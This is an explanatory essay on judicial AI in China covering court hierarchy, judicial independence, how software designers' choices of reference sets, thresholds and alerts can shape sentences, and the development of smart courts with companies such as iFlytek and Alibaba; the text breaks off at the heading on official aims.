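# Judicial AI and Central State Control over Courts

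## What is judicial independence, and how are Chinese courts organised?

Judicial AI is software that does or assists part of a court's work. Some systems register claims, warn of deadlines or find earlier judgments for a judge to compare, and the newest draft passages of judgments. Courts in many countries use such tools, but China's have gone especially far in building them into judges' daily work. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) makes policy for every court below it, and the Communist Party leads them all. The software's designers decide which past cases a judge sees and who is told when the judge departs from them, which could give the designers influence over judgments. How much influence depends on what judges were free to decide before the software arrived.

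### Adjudication and discretion

Adjudication is the process by which a court decides a legal dispute. A judge establishes the facts from the evidence, finds the legal rule that covers them, and applies it to reach a result that binds the parties. The law often allows more than one result, and a judge's freedom to choose among them is called discretion.

Judges' discretion is clearest in sentencing. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), told the national legislature about a swindler surnamed Ma, who cheated 15 families out of more than 2 million yuan by organising several women to marry and quickly divorce. The court sentenced Ma to twelve years in prison, according to the SPC's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Article 266 of China's Criminal Law prescribes ten years or more, or life, for fraud on this scale, and a fixed term for a single offence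 normally stops at fifteen. Ten or fourteen years would also have been lawful. A judge has to choose by weighing such things as a confession, repayment of the money and the harm to the victims, so two conscientious judges could give sentences years apart on the same facts.

### Independence from outsiders and from superiors

The standard international text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985), which a UN congress on crime prevention drew up in Milan. Principle 2 requires judges to decide on the facts and the law without improper influences, pressures or interference, "from any quarter or for any reason". This covers both external independence, which is freedom from pressure by government, party, litigants or others outside the court, and internal independence, which is freedom from direction by superiors and higher courts, except through appeal.

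A court can be independent as an institution while its judges are not, for example if no minister interferes with its work but the court's president dictates every judgment. A draft declaration that the United Nations (1985) circulated in the same period states more explicitly that "Judges individually shall be free" to decide according to their own assessment of the facts and understanding of the law.

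The Basic Principles leave some room for management, though. Principle 4 forbids "inappropriate or unwarranted interference" in the judicial process, which implies that some supervision is warranted, and Principle 14 treats the assignment of cases to judges as an internal matter for the court. A court president who can choose which judge hears a case has considerable influence over the result without ever mentioning it to the judge. The standard therefore does not settle every dispute about internal control, including much of the argument over court software.

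### Courts, committees and the party

China has four levels of courts: basic courts in counties and urban districts, intermediate courts mostly in cities, a high court in each province, and the Supreme People's Court (SPC) in Beijing. Most cases start in a basic court. The losing party can normally appeal once, to the court above, which may uphold the judgment, change it or send the case back. Courts can reopen even a final judgment through retrial procedures. The SPC accepted only 29,154 cases in 2025. It has more influence when it tells other courts how to read the law, and that year it issued 15 formal interpretations, 20 "guiding cases" and 641 "typical cases". Lower courts may not issue their own interpretations, according to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026).

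A single judge hears each simple case. Other cases go to a collegiate panel of three, five or seven members, formed for that case and sometimes including lay assessors. Each judge belongs to a division, such as civil or criminal, led by a division chief. The vice-presidents and president rank above the chiefs. These court leaders manage judges and are responsible for political as well as legal results.

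A court's highest decision-making body is its adjudication committee, made up of its leaders and senior judges. The committee considers major cases involving diplomacy, national security or social stability, as well as difficult legal questions. Members vote in ascending order of rank so that junior members do not simply follow the chair. They need not have attended the trial. They read the trial panel's submission and may ask for the file or the recordings. The panel must carry out the committee's decision.

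The party exercises authority over the courts in several ways. Court leaders are party members, and Zhang Jun is both president and party secretary of the SPC. The party also has political-legal committees, from the centre down to the counties, which oversee and coordinate the courts, prosecutors and police in their area. These committees do not hear cases, but one that includes both the police chief and the court president can affect the outcome of a case. In anti-crime campaigns, guilty verdicts have often resulted from coordination among the three agencies rather than from the trial, according to research surveyed in *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024). Individual party leaders also used to send instructions to court leaders, who passed them to the judge in charge. This was common in the 2000s, but reforms under Xi Jinping have reduced it.

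The party-state, meaning the government and the party that leads it as one system, openly rejects judicial independence in the Western sense. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), told senior judges to resist it as an erroneous Western idea. Official documents do refer to independent adjudication, but in a narrower sense. The Constitution gives independence to the court as an institution, so other members of the court may share in a judge's decision. Judges are protected from interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, but the list does not include the party. In its 2020 rules on judicial responsibility (*关于深化司法责任制综合配套改革的实施意见*), the SPC told its staff to uphold the party's "absolute leadership" over judicial work.

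### From case approval to lifelong liability

For decades, a Chinese judge who had heard a case could not issue a judgment without approval from superiors. The judge drafted the judgment and gave it to the division chief, who passed it to the court president if the matter seemed to need it. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Shall Undergo Review and Approval Before Rendering Judgments* (2018), these superiors could correct the facts, the law, the wording or the result, or order a rewrite. More serious cases went from the panel to a divisional meeting and then to the adjudication committee.

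Case approval let an experienced colleague catch a bad judgment before it did harm, which was useful in the first decades of the People's Republic, when many judges had little legal training. But no statute provided for the practice. People who had not heard the witnesses made the final decision, and the judge who signed the judgment took the blame for errors that a superior might have introduced. The practice also made interference easy, since anyone with influence over the division chief could influence the judgment. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) recounts that the system's secrecy led to widespread corruption.

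In 2014 the party's Central Committee made the rule of law the theme of its reform programme. The following September, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) turned the part about judges into rules in its *最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见* (2015), or Opinions on judicial responsibility, with the slogan "let those who adjudicate judge, and let those who judge take responsibility". Article 5 made random assignment of cases the norm. Article 6 stopped court leaders from signing off on cases they had not heard, except those that went to the adjudication committee. Under Article 23, leaders could no longer say which outcome they favoured in someone else's case, except in the committee or a meeting of professional judges.

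Judges' new freedom came with personal liability. Article 25 makes them answerable for life for the quality of the cases they handle, but they can be punished only for deliberately breaking the law, or for gross negligence that leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. They are not blamed when a judgment is reversed because of new evidence, a change in the law or a defensible disagreement over what a provision means. Perhaps the cleverest rule is Article 33, which makes a judge who gives in to an official's interference without recording it liable for the wrong judgment that follows.

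Studies that Papagianneas reviews found that this partly worked. Judges with lifelong responsibility for their cases became more willing to resist their superiors, and leaders hesitated to leave a written record that might look bad if the political climate changed. Other researchers found that leaders instead kept their involvement off the record. Judges also have good reason not to record a division chief's name when their promotion depends on that chief.

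The reform also put court leaders under conflicting pressures. Article 24 kept their right to demand reports on certain sensitive or difficult cases, later known as the Four Types of Cases. They could not change the panel's opinion, but they could send the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice the panel may ignore, or to the adjudication committee, whose decision the panel must follow. Article 27 made leaders liable for neglecting or misusing their supervisory powers. Many therefore supervised as little as they could, then complained that judgments were becoming inconsistent and that they were losing track of sensitive cases. The Supreme People's Court conceded in its *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* (2018) that some places had not carried out the reform properly. It has since written more detailed rules for supervision and, from 2023, promoted a practice in which court leaders again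 read draft judgments before they are issued.

### The normative state and the prerogative state

Scholars often explain this mixture of freer judges and retained control using the idea of the "dual state", which the German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel developed to analyse the Nazi regime. One part, the normative state, follows reliable legal rules. The other, the prerogative state, acts on political grounds and can set those rules aside. Papagianneas applies the idea to China, where the party-state leaves disputes that do not touch its vital interests to ordinary law, because predictable courts help the economy and its own legitimacy, but keeps the power to step in when it sees a threat. He treats supervision by court leaders as one of the ways it intervenes in cases. Most litigants do not encounter this intervention, since the great majority of cases are routine and a single judge decides them.

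The legal scholar Donald Clarke rejects the comparison because Nazi Germany inherited a working legal order that the new regime disrupted, whereas the People's Republic had none to inherit. He also argues that Chinese law gives people too little with which to resist arbitrary power, and that the same officials operate both supposed halves of the state. Papagianneas concedes part of this and describes a system of rules that exists inside the prerogative state at the party's discretion. He maintains that the rules still matter because citizens use them and judges have an interest in extending them.

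Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*, analysed more than 1.6 million judicial documents and found that courts accepted 79% more lawsuits against the government in 2020 than in 2014. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *The Rise of China's Judiciary and Its Limits*, reports that over those years plaintiffs' success rate rose from 13.7% to 19.8% in cases against the police, and from 9.6% to 14.9% in challenges to police detention. The rise is hard to reconcile with the view that law gives citizens nothing to use against the state. Still, more than five in six people who challenged a detention in 2020 lost. A dual state would produce roughly that result, but so would a large number of weak claims, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from these percentages.

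### Caseload and judges

A reserve power to intervene in cases is useful only if officials can spot the ones that call for it, and the volume of cases makes that difficult. Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million matters in 2025, 10.8% more than in 2024. In 2015, local courts accepted 19.511 million, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2016). Of the 36.2 million matters concluded in 2025, 22.3 million were civil or commercial, 10.5 million concerned the enforcement of earlier decisions, 1.56 million were criminal, and about 740,000 were administrative, mostly suits against government bodies.

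The number of judges is less certain. A reform that began in 2014 made judges requalify for a limited number of posts and reduced their number from about 200,000 to 120,000 by 2017. The SPC had not updated that total when China Justice Observer looked into it some years later. *Chinese courts see improvement in case filing efficiency*, a Xinhua dispatch in Ukrainian News, gives about 127,000 for a year that seems from the caseload to be 2021. *China has over 341,000 people's assessors* (Cao, 2025) reports that China had more than 341,000 lay assessors at the end of 2024, triple the number of judges, which implies roughly 114,000 judges.

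With 120,000 judges, the 2025 total comes to about 312 matters each. This overstates the number of separate disputes, because one lawsuit can generate several case numbers as it moves through jurisdiction, trial, appeal and retrial. Some courts also split cases that belong together to raise their totals, a practice that the law professor Gu Peidong criticises in *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考* and ties to a pursuit of "judicial GDP". The figure is about 181 per judge if only first-instance cases are counted. However, the figure excludes disputes that mediators settled before trial, and caseloads in busy cities are far above average. Judges in Shenzhen handled 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, an increase their court credits to an AI system (Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). At that pace, a division chief cannot read everything the judges produce.

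### Three kinds of software

Courts use software to help with both workload and supervision, and the programs work in three main ways. The oldest programs apply fixed rules. A programmer writes a condition and a response, such as alerting the judge when a deadline is ten days away. The program then does the same thing every time, and anyone who can read the rule can check it.

A statistical matching program turns each past judgment into a set of features, such as the charge, the sum of money and whether the defendant confessed, and measures how similar a new case is to the past ones. It can then show the judge the closest matches or calculate the usual sentence in those cases. The result depends on which judgments are in the collection and which features the program compares, and the judge may know neither.

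Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets them write. Given a case file, a model can summarise the evidence or draft the reasoning of a judgment in fluent legal prose. The model does not follow a single rule that a judge could inspect, and the same file can yield different drafts on different days. The Supreme People's Court describes its approach to AI systems as cautious. It says they may only assist, and only a judge can bear responsibility for the judgment.

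## How can software move a decision from the judge to its designers?

Even when a judge signs every judgment, the software's designers can take over much of the decision by settling beforehand what the judge sees, which answer the software suggests and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers described this shift in government offices before lawyers examined it in courts.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

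In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens directly and have room to decide how a rule applies to them. He argued that their many decisions effectively become the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed the role of such officials in two areas of Dutch government.

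Student grants are one example. Officials used to know many of the applicants and judged each one's circumstances, sometimes arbitrarily. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education, and officials decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters, but each step it automated forced it to standardise the steps before. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in detail, and clerks only typed in forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. When students began to enter their own data, the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build the system, manage it or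 answer complaints but don't decide ordinary cases.

The other area, speeding fines, involved judges. Until 1990 a Dutch driver might talk a police officer into a warning, persuade a prosecutor to lower the fine, or go before a court. Afterwards a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

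Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automating decisions, since a computer is not influenced by details such as whether an applicant came by car. But they argued that discretion had moved to the people who turned the statute into a decision tree, because those people chose the definitions and gave vague terms a precise meaning. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

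Bovens and Zouridis expressly leave judges' work out of their article, although Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, counts judges among street-level bureaucrats. Bovens and Zouridis also thought that automation suited laws with an "if this, then that" structure much better than laws that tell an official to weigh several interests. Sentencing is mostly weighing, so it should be fairly safe from automation. Statistical matching weakens that protection, because nobody has to write a rule for how much weight a confession gets if a program can calculate the sentences courts usually gave people who confessed.

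### Programmers as rule-makers

American administrative law has separate procedures for making general rules, which the public can comment on, and for deciding individual cases, in which the person affected gets notice and a hearing. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems make rules and decide cases at once, without the safeguards of either procedure. Programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, usually unintentionally, because they rarely know the policy well and find yes-or-no questions easier to write. For example, US food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well be tempted to code only the three-month limit.

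Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Although caseworkers reviewed the results before they became final, the system still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron blames this partly on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. Green is similarly pessimistic about human oversight.

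Colorado's errors came to light because they contradicted written law. A sentencing system could influence judges in ways that are harder to catch. If the law allows a sentence of one to three years, a program could steer judges towards 24 months or towards 30 without breaking any rule.

### Equitable and codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish two ideals that every court system combines. In equitable justice, a judge considers the individual case and uses moral judgment within the limits of the law. Codified justice routinely applies standard procedures to a set of facts. It is older than AI, and their examples include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use for disability benefits. They predict that AI will shift the balance towards codified justice, because it is cheaper and at least looks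 impartial.

They also expect the change to affect what people want from courts. Lawyers and the public who get used to uniform results may come to value uniformity more and individual judgment less, which would make the next system easier to introduce. They offer no measurements to support this prediction and do not think the outcome is inevitable. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, compares the change with video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but the referee keeps the final say on penalties and sendings-off, where fairness has always mattered as well as the rule. The reviewer worries that constant advice from the screen may make those decisions more mechanical too.

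### Hierarchical and coordinate courts

The same program can have quite different effects depending on who runs the court. In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška contrasted two ways to organise judicial authority. In the hierarchical type, career officials work in ranks, superiors regularly review their juniors' decisions, and everyone relies on the written file. In the coordinate type, decision-makers have roughly equal standing, often include lay people such as jurors, and give decisions that others seldom reopen. Damaška separately distinguished states that use courts mainly to settle disputes from states that use them to carry out policy. Civil courts on the European continent, for example, are fairly hierarchical but mostly settle disputes.

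China's courts are hierarchical, and the party-state openly expects them to carry out policy. Showing a norm on a judge's screen extends a power that superiors already had, and a judge used to review from above has less reason to find it strange. It could also carry a policy from the SPC to a county courtroom without depending on each division chief in between. In a coordinate court, the same norm would clash with the expectation that judges decide for themselves, and often nobody would have the power to impose it on every court.

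American courts come closer to the coordinate type, but they have been building hierarchies. *Managerial Courts* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer 2026) describes how the court in Miami-Dade County, Florida, responded when foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000 within a few years. It hired case managers, who attached to each file a top sheet flagging legal and evidentiary problems for the judge. It also issued a 53-page book of standard instructions and checklists. The paper finds similar methods across state courts, often meant to narrow judges' discretion, and many are now built into software bought from private firms.

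### Seven choices that carry discretion

A system's designer is whoever chooses its data, categories, thresholds and recipients. This may be a court's leadership, a ministry, a party body or a firm, and several of them often share the work. In Colorado, state employees wrote the tables of rules and a contractor built the software that applied them. The table in this section lists the design choices that matter most in a court and who would have made each one without software.

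| Design choice | What the designer settles | Who settled it without software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Categories of case | Which facts make two cases the same kind | The legislature for the offence, then the trial judge for the details |
| Reference set | Which past judgments stand for normal practice | The judge and the lawyers, who looked for earlier cases and argued about them |
| Threshold | How far a draft may differ before an alert appears | A superior who read the draft, or an appeal court afterwards |
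| Default text | Which wording stands unless the judge changes it | The judge or a clerk, from earlier judgments or paper forms |
| Required justification | Which departures the judge must explain | The legislature and appeal courts, through the general duty to give reasons |
| Who is notified | Whether an alert goes to the judge alone or also to a superior | The judge, who chose whom to consult, or a chief who demanded to see the draft |
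| What counts in appraisal | Which figures affect a judge's career | Court leaders, from inspections, statistics and reputation |

Categories can be the strictest item, though they may look the most technical. In 2005 Florida's online form for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Caseworkers could not overrule the form, because there was no other way to apply. A judge can interpret a statute generously but cannot add a missing option to a form by interpreting it. Contini and Reiling compared digital court platforms in Italy, the Netherlands and the Court of Justice of the European Union, and found that the platforms can constrain people more powerfully than the law does.

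Requiring judges to justify disagreeing with the software discourages disagreement because each explanation takes time. Suppose a judge has 300 cases a year, a fifth of them set off an alert, and each explanation takes half an hour. Disagreeing every time would take 30 hours, most of a working week, while agreeing would take no extra time. The judge will probably still object in important cases but let small differences go.

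The software's other design choices can constrain judges much more when its alerts reach superiors or count in appraisals. An alert that only the judge sees is a reminder, but if a copy goes to the division chief, or the number of alerts enters the judge's annual score, ignoring it can affect the judge's career. Choosing who sees information can also protect judges. The family court in Johnson County, Kansas, sorts cases with an online survey, and a judge there told Engstrom and colleagues that the court hides the answers from judges and lawyers so that nobody feels prejudged.

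### A displayed norm

An invented example shows how much a designer can change without giving an order. Suppose judges in one province give an average sentence of 24 months for a certain kind of theft, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6 months. If the sentences follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 18 and 30 months. The court's software now displays a norm, and each judge gives a sentence halfway between that norm and the sentence he or she would otherwise have given.

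| What the software does | Average sentence | Spread (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24 months | 6 months |
| Displays a norm of 24 | 24 months | 3 months |
| Displays a norm of 30 | 27 months | 3 months |
| Displays 24, but only to judges below it | about 25.2 months | about 4.6 months |

With a norm of 24 months, the sentences of harsh and lenient judges move closer together and the average doesn't change. With a norm of 30 months, a judge who would have given 18 months gives 24, and one who would have given 36 gives 33. About five defendants in six get a longer sentence than they would have without the software. Without any instruction to judges, the average sentence rises by three months, which adds up to 250 more years in prison for every 1,000 defendants.

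More generally, if judges move a fraction *w* of the way to a norm *N*, the average becomes (1 − *w*) × 24 + *w* × *N*, and the spread becomes (1 − *w*) × 6. The spread doesn't depend on the norm, so a court that measures only consistency would report the same success with a norm of 30 as with one of 24.

The designer could arrive at 30 without falsifying anything, by drawing the reference set from the years of an anti-crime campaign or by leaving out suspended sentences. In the last row of the table, the norm is accurate, but the alert appears only when a sentence is too lenient. That choice alone raises the average sentence by more than a month.

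The lasting effect depends on whether the judges' own views change. If they come to regard their new sentences as normal, the designer can recalculate the norm from recent judgments and get 27 months, which now accurately describes practice. If they keep their old views and only adjust to the screen each time, the effect fades as the norm is updated, and the average sentence falls from 27 months to 25.5 and then 24.75.

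The example assumes that judges move halfway towards 30, which may be too much. If they moved only a tenth of the way, the average would rise to 24.6. The example also treats all the thefts as alike. Part of the spread in real sentences reflects real differences, such as whether the thief repaid the money, and a norm that ignores repayment shrinks those differences too. But a wide spread can be a serious injustice. Engstrom and colleagues cite an inspection of US disability hearings in which judges in the same office granted from 9% to 95% of claims. An accurate norm might help those claimants a lot.

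### How software differs from statutes, guidelines and appeals

Limits on judges' discretion are not new, and a statutory minimum of ten years constrains a judge far more than a suggestion from software. According to *Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), American policymakers built statistical assessments of offenders' risk into parole guidelines in the 1970s and sentencing guidelines in the 1980s. Supporters of newer tools cite that history to defend them. The article disputes this defence. I think the defence is partly right, but only where the new tools are as open as the old guidelines were.

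The US Sentencing Commission publishes its guidelines, so a defence lawyer can look up the range and check the calculation, whereas software's reference set may be known only to the firm and a few court staff. But courts had hidden guidance before they had software. Engstrom and colleagues describe an "internal law" of training manuals, assignment protocols and performance measures that guides American judges without public rulemaking. A designer who published the reference set and thresholds would be more open than many courts are now.

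Software can also influence a decision before the judge makes it. An appeal comes after the judge has decided and given reasons, so anyone can compare the original decision with the one on appeal. A software prompt reaches the judge during drafting, and the parties never learn what the sentence would have been without it. Intervening early does have an advantage, since appeals correct only the cases that somebody appeals. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this leaves many errors uncorrected where most litigants have no lawyer, whereas software can check every draft.

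A legislature also has legal authority to bind judges, which the designer of a norm usually lacks, so courts describe such norms as advice. Advice can still influence judges. The federal sentencing guidelines bound American judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Nancy Gertner, then a federal judge, wrote in a passage quoted in *Machine Learning's Role In Sentencing* that judges received very little training in how to use their considerable discretion. Judges with so little training may welcome a suggested number.

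The hardest difference to repair is in how a defendant can challenge the decision. A defendant can argue that a statute does not apply or that the judge misread a guideline. To contest the norm of 30 months, the defendant would have to find out that the judge saw it, that it changed the sentence and that the designer chose the reference set badly. The judgment would show only a lawful and ordinary sentence of 27 months. Dutch students could at least challenge the grant agency's reading of the travel rules in a court outside the agency. But when the courts run the software and the highest court sets its terms, an appeal goes to judges who work with the same norm.

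## Who built China's smart courts, and who sets their aims?

The party's leaders set the direction for China's smart courts, and the Supreme People's Court (SPC) turns it into plans and rules. Provincial and city courts have commissioned much of the software from technology companies. Local courts long had considerable freedom over what they built, but the SPC is now moving all of them onto a single platform.

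### From intranets to smart courts

In 1986 Zheng Tianxiang, then president of the SPC, told the national legislature that his court and the provincial high courts were studying how computers could help manage courts and adjudicate cases, as far as the country's finances allowed. In August 1995 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court tested an intranet, a private network connecting a court's computers. Courts in Shanghai and Beijing followed. These early networks shared codes, data formats and applications, but the uniformity did not last.

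In 2013 the SPC issued a five-year plan for "informatisation", the official word for moving work onto computers and networks. As Papagianneas recounts, the SPC reserved the right to plan all new information management systems, but let local courts develop their own applications if these met national technical standards. Local courts developed many of the best-known smart-court systems under this exception.

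The SPC itself built three public websites, which publish judgments, broadcast hearings and let parties follow their cases. The judgments site held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022 and supplied data for many later programs. Because local courts had to upload their decisions, the site also let the SPC see more of what they were doing. From 2021 the SPC cut back what the public could see, and researchers whom Papagianneas cites found that many criminal and administrative cases had disappeared. Publication has since picked up, to nearly 11 million judgments in 2025. Still, outsiders have only part of the courts' record against which to check a system's reference set.

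The political push came from above the courts. In October 2014 the Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, adopted the rule-of-law programme. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) describes the software as the courts' way of making the programme's judicial reforms succeed. Zhou Qiang, the SPC's president at the time, introduced the term "smart court" in his annual report in 2016. He wanted an information system by the end of 2017 that would "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process". Court leaders no longer signed off on most judgments, and the system would record each step judges took without them.

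In April 2017 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued its *Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction*, which told all courts to build smart court systems. The SPC defined a smart court as one that handles all its business online, discloses the whole process as the law requires and offers "intelligent" services. It also asked for early warnings and for a trial process that managers could trace in full.

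### Local trials and national rules

Papagianneas calls the usual method of Chinese reform "fragmented experimentation". The central authorities set a goal, local bodies try different ways of reaching it, and the centre then turns the results it likes into common standards. Before 2017, for example, the SPC chose two provincial high courts to build pilot "e-courts" and got two quite different systems. Jilin's moved existing procedures online for every type of case and connected the courts with police and prosecutors. Zhejiang's dealt only with disputes over purchases on Taobao and Tmall, two Alibaba shopping sites, and relied on the company's data and cloud computing.

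Zhejiang's version became the model. The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in 2017 to hear internet-related disputes entirely online, and Beijing and Guangzhou got similar courts in 2018. That year, the SPC also replaced the three courts' own regulations with national provisions and widened the range of cases they could hear.

For ordinary courts, the last step took longer. The SPC issued rules for online litigation and online mediation in 2021. In 2022, the year it issued its opinions on AI, it also issued rules on how smart courts should operate. Every court must follow these rules, which override local ones.

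The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, publishes an annual report on court informatisation, which is one way of choosing which local experiments deserve attention before national rules are made. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, examined two of the model cases in the 2020 edition. The court in Yibin, Sichuan, had built a supervision platform because judges were resisting supervision and their leaders feared accusations of interference. Jiangxi's high court had built an "e-assistant" to relieve overworked judges, and contrasted it with systems designed for managers. Both systems record each step a judge takes, and Papagianneas concludes that both strengthened supervision and narrowed discretion. He infers this from accounts of what the systems can do, given by judicial officials and court-affiliated researchers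 who had every reason to present their projects well. He did not measure how judges behaved.

The SPC listed the problems with this method in its plan for 2019–2023. By then 96% of courts had personnel management systems, and every court could record and monitor all its case information. But departments exchanged little data, and some courts cared more about building systems than using them. Local systems also followed different technical standards, so they could not easily work together. Papagianneas adds that local courts may not want their systems to work together, since sharing data makes a court easier to supervise from above. Courts can cite security rules to justify refusing.

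The SPC adopted a further plan for 2021–2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot compare its numerical targets with the results. The available figures come from the SPC's own reporting. According to a research report it published in 2022, courts used online litigation in 18% of trials by the end of 2021, up 17 percentage points from 2016. The SPC declared the third phase of informatisation complete and announced a fourth, whose goals include full integration of systems.

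### One network for every court

Zhang Jun, who succeeded Zhou as president of the SPC, has made integration, officially called "one network", one of his main projects. Two recent documents support it. The SPC's Sixth Five-Year Reform Outline (2024–2028) uses the newer term "digital courts". In 2025 the party's Central Committee issued opinions on adjudication in the new era, which require every court to handle cases and office work on one network and one platform. Zhu and Finder explain that the party's opinions carry more authority, while the outline gives lower courts more detail. They also note that Xi Jinping and other party leaders commented on a draft of the SPC's 2026 work report before Zhang delivered it.

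In an annex to that report, the Supreme People's Court says the platform replaces information systems that courts had each built for themselves, which did not connect or share data. This made litigation harder for the parties and management less uniform. The new platform has a single entrance for filing, mediation, litigation, enforcement, petitions and the freezing of assets. Two central bodies, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Finance, supported the project.

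The platform gives managers much more information than the systems it replaces. It collects trial data from the whole country in real time and turns it into charts. It gathers the lawsuits and petitions that one person or company has in any Chinese court, so that judges can coordinate related cases and spot sham litigation. It also combines trial management with staff management. The SPC says this shifts supervision from checking cases afterwards to giving warnings during them and preventing problems before they arise. It also says it wants to supervise every case from start to finish, which would let a division chief follow far more cases than one person could read.

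By March 2026 some courts had piloted the platform and courts nationwide had begun a trial run. Eight areas had used it for more than six months: Zhejiang, Tibet, Qinghai, Sichuan, Henan, Guangxi, Liaoning and the courts of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that administers its own towns and farms. The SPC reports that these areas had lower rates of appeal and of applications for retrial than the national average. This is weak evidence for the platform, because the SPC does not say how their rates compared with the average before the trial. A better figure comes from Hunan, where the share of first-instance civil cases filed online rose by 15 percentage points after the pilot began. But online filing measures only convenience, and is little evidence of progress on the platform's other official purpose, making courts apply the law consistently.

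The platform could give the SPC far more power over the design of court systems. A court with its own system could set its own alerts, and a bad choice affected only that court. On a single platform, the SPC could change an alert threshold for every court, and any improvement or mistake would affect them all. It is unclear how much local courts will still be able to adjust.

### Companies and court engineers

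Chinese courts employ too few technicians to build systems of this kind themselves, so they depend on companies. In 2017 the Shanghai High People's Court began work on the "206 System", which checks evidence and helps police, prosecutors and judges handle criminal cases. The court's partner was iFlytek, a company best known for voice recognition. Cui Yadong, then the court's president, later recalled that iFlytek assigned more than 300 technicians, 79 of them at the court's own base and 226 at company headquarters. Judges, prosecutors and police officers joined the same task force. The legal staff explained what they needed, and the engineers looked for an algorithm that could do it.

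The arrangement was more than an ordinary purchase, since nobody knew at the start whether the product would work. iFlytek still seems to have done well in the market. It reported 459 million yuan in revenue from court services for the first half of 2019, up by almost a third.

Among the other companies, Thunisoft has a subsidiary that specialises in legal data analysis, Tencent provides courts with cloud storage and computing, and Baidu helped the Beijing Internet Court build a blockchain, a tamper-resistant record that the court uses for evidence. In 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology also gave three law schools a total of about 142 million yuan to develop court technology with local courts and companies of their choice.

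Alibaba's role raises the most obvious conflict of interest. It helped design and run the Hangzhou Internet Court, where it verifies identities through its payment service Alipay and stores electronic evidence. The court also hears disputes over sales on Alibaba's shopping sites. Scholars cited by Papagianneas object that this lets a company shape the court that regulates its business. No one in that literature reports a case in which Alibaba improperly influenced a judgment, but a party who suspected such influence would find it hard to check.

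### Who writes the specification?

Procurement documents show in more detail how courts and contractors divide the work. Shanghai's courts wrote the specification for the second phase of their "digital court", which is to provide shared tools for applications that help judges, serve the public and supervise cases. They cite the SPC's reform outline and a city government AI plan as its basis. They asked for twelve software modules within a year and reserved the right to supervise the contractor's testing, installation and integration. The contractor must supply at least twelve developers and seven support staff, and report every week.

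One module is an engine that applies more than 180 review rules. When a case reaches a stage such as filing, assignment or hearing, the engine selects the relevant rules, extracts the facts they need and passes them to a language model. The results then go to the judge's AI assistant. The rules cover five general checks, such as whether the court has jurisdiction, and eleven types of case, including credit card disputes and claims over injuries at work. Another module lets court staff define the "elements" of a case, meaning the facts the software looks for, and specify where to find them.

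The buyer therefore settles the categories, and the contractor turns them into working software. Much of the discretion lies between these steps. Users enter a legal rule, and the system converts it into a prompt, a written instruction to the language model. Staff mark the correct answers in a set of test cases, and the system checks each new version of the prompt against them. Whoever marks the answers has considerable influence over how the software applies the law. Ordinary developers can see only the prompts they worked on, while administrators can see them all. The access rules make no provision for the parties or the judge who receives the result. Judges can complain that the software cited the wrong provision or found an irrelevant case, and developers are to use the complaints to improve it.

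Shanghai's courts also ordered a filter that screens the language models' inputs and outputs. It covers politics, pornography, banned goods, violence and terrorism, and abusive language, and it can give prepared answers to sensitive questions. These categories look like those of a general moderation product, so they do not prove that anybody wants to screen judgments for their politics. In a case with a political subject, however, the filter could block a summary or replace an answer that the judge needs.

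One specification cannot represent all of China, and it does not show who drafted it. A court with few engineers may well have relied on the company that built the first phase to draft it. But Shanghai was still commissioning its own technical foundations after the SPC issued the Sixth Outline. It relied partly on central materials, since the contractor has to connect a legal language model from Faxin, the legal database that the SPC launched in 2016.

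### The official aims

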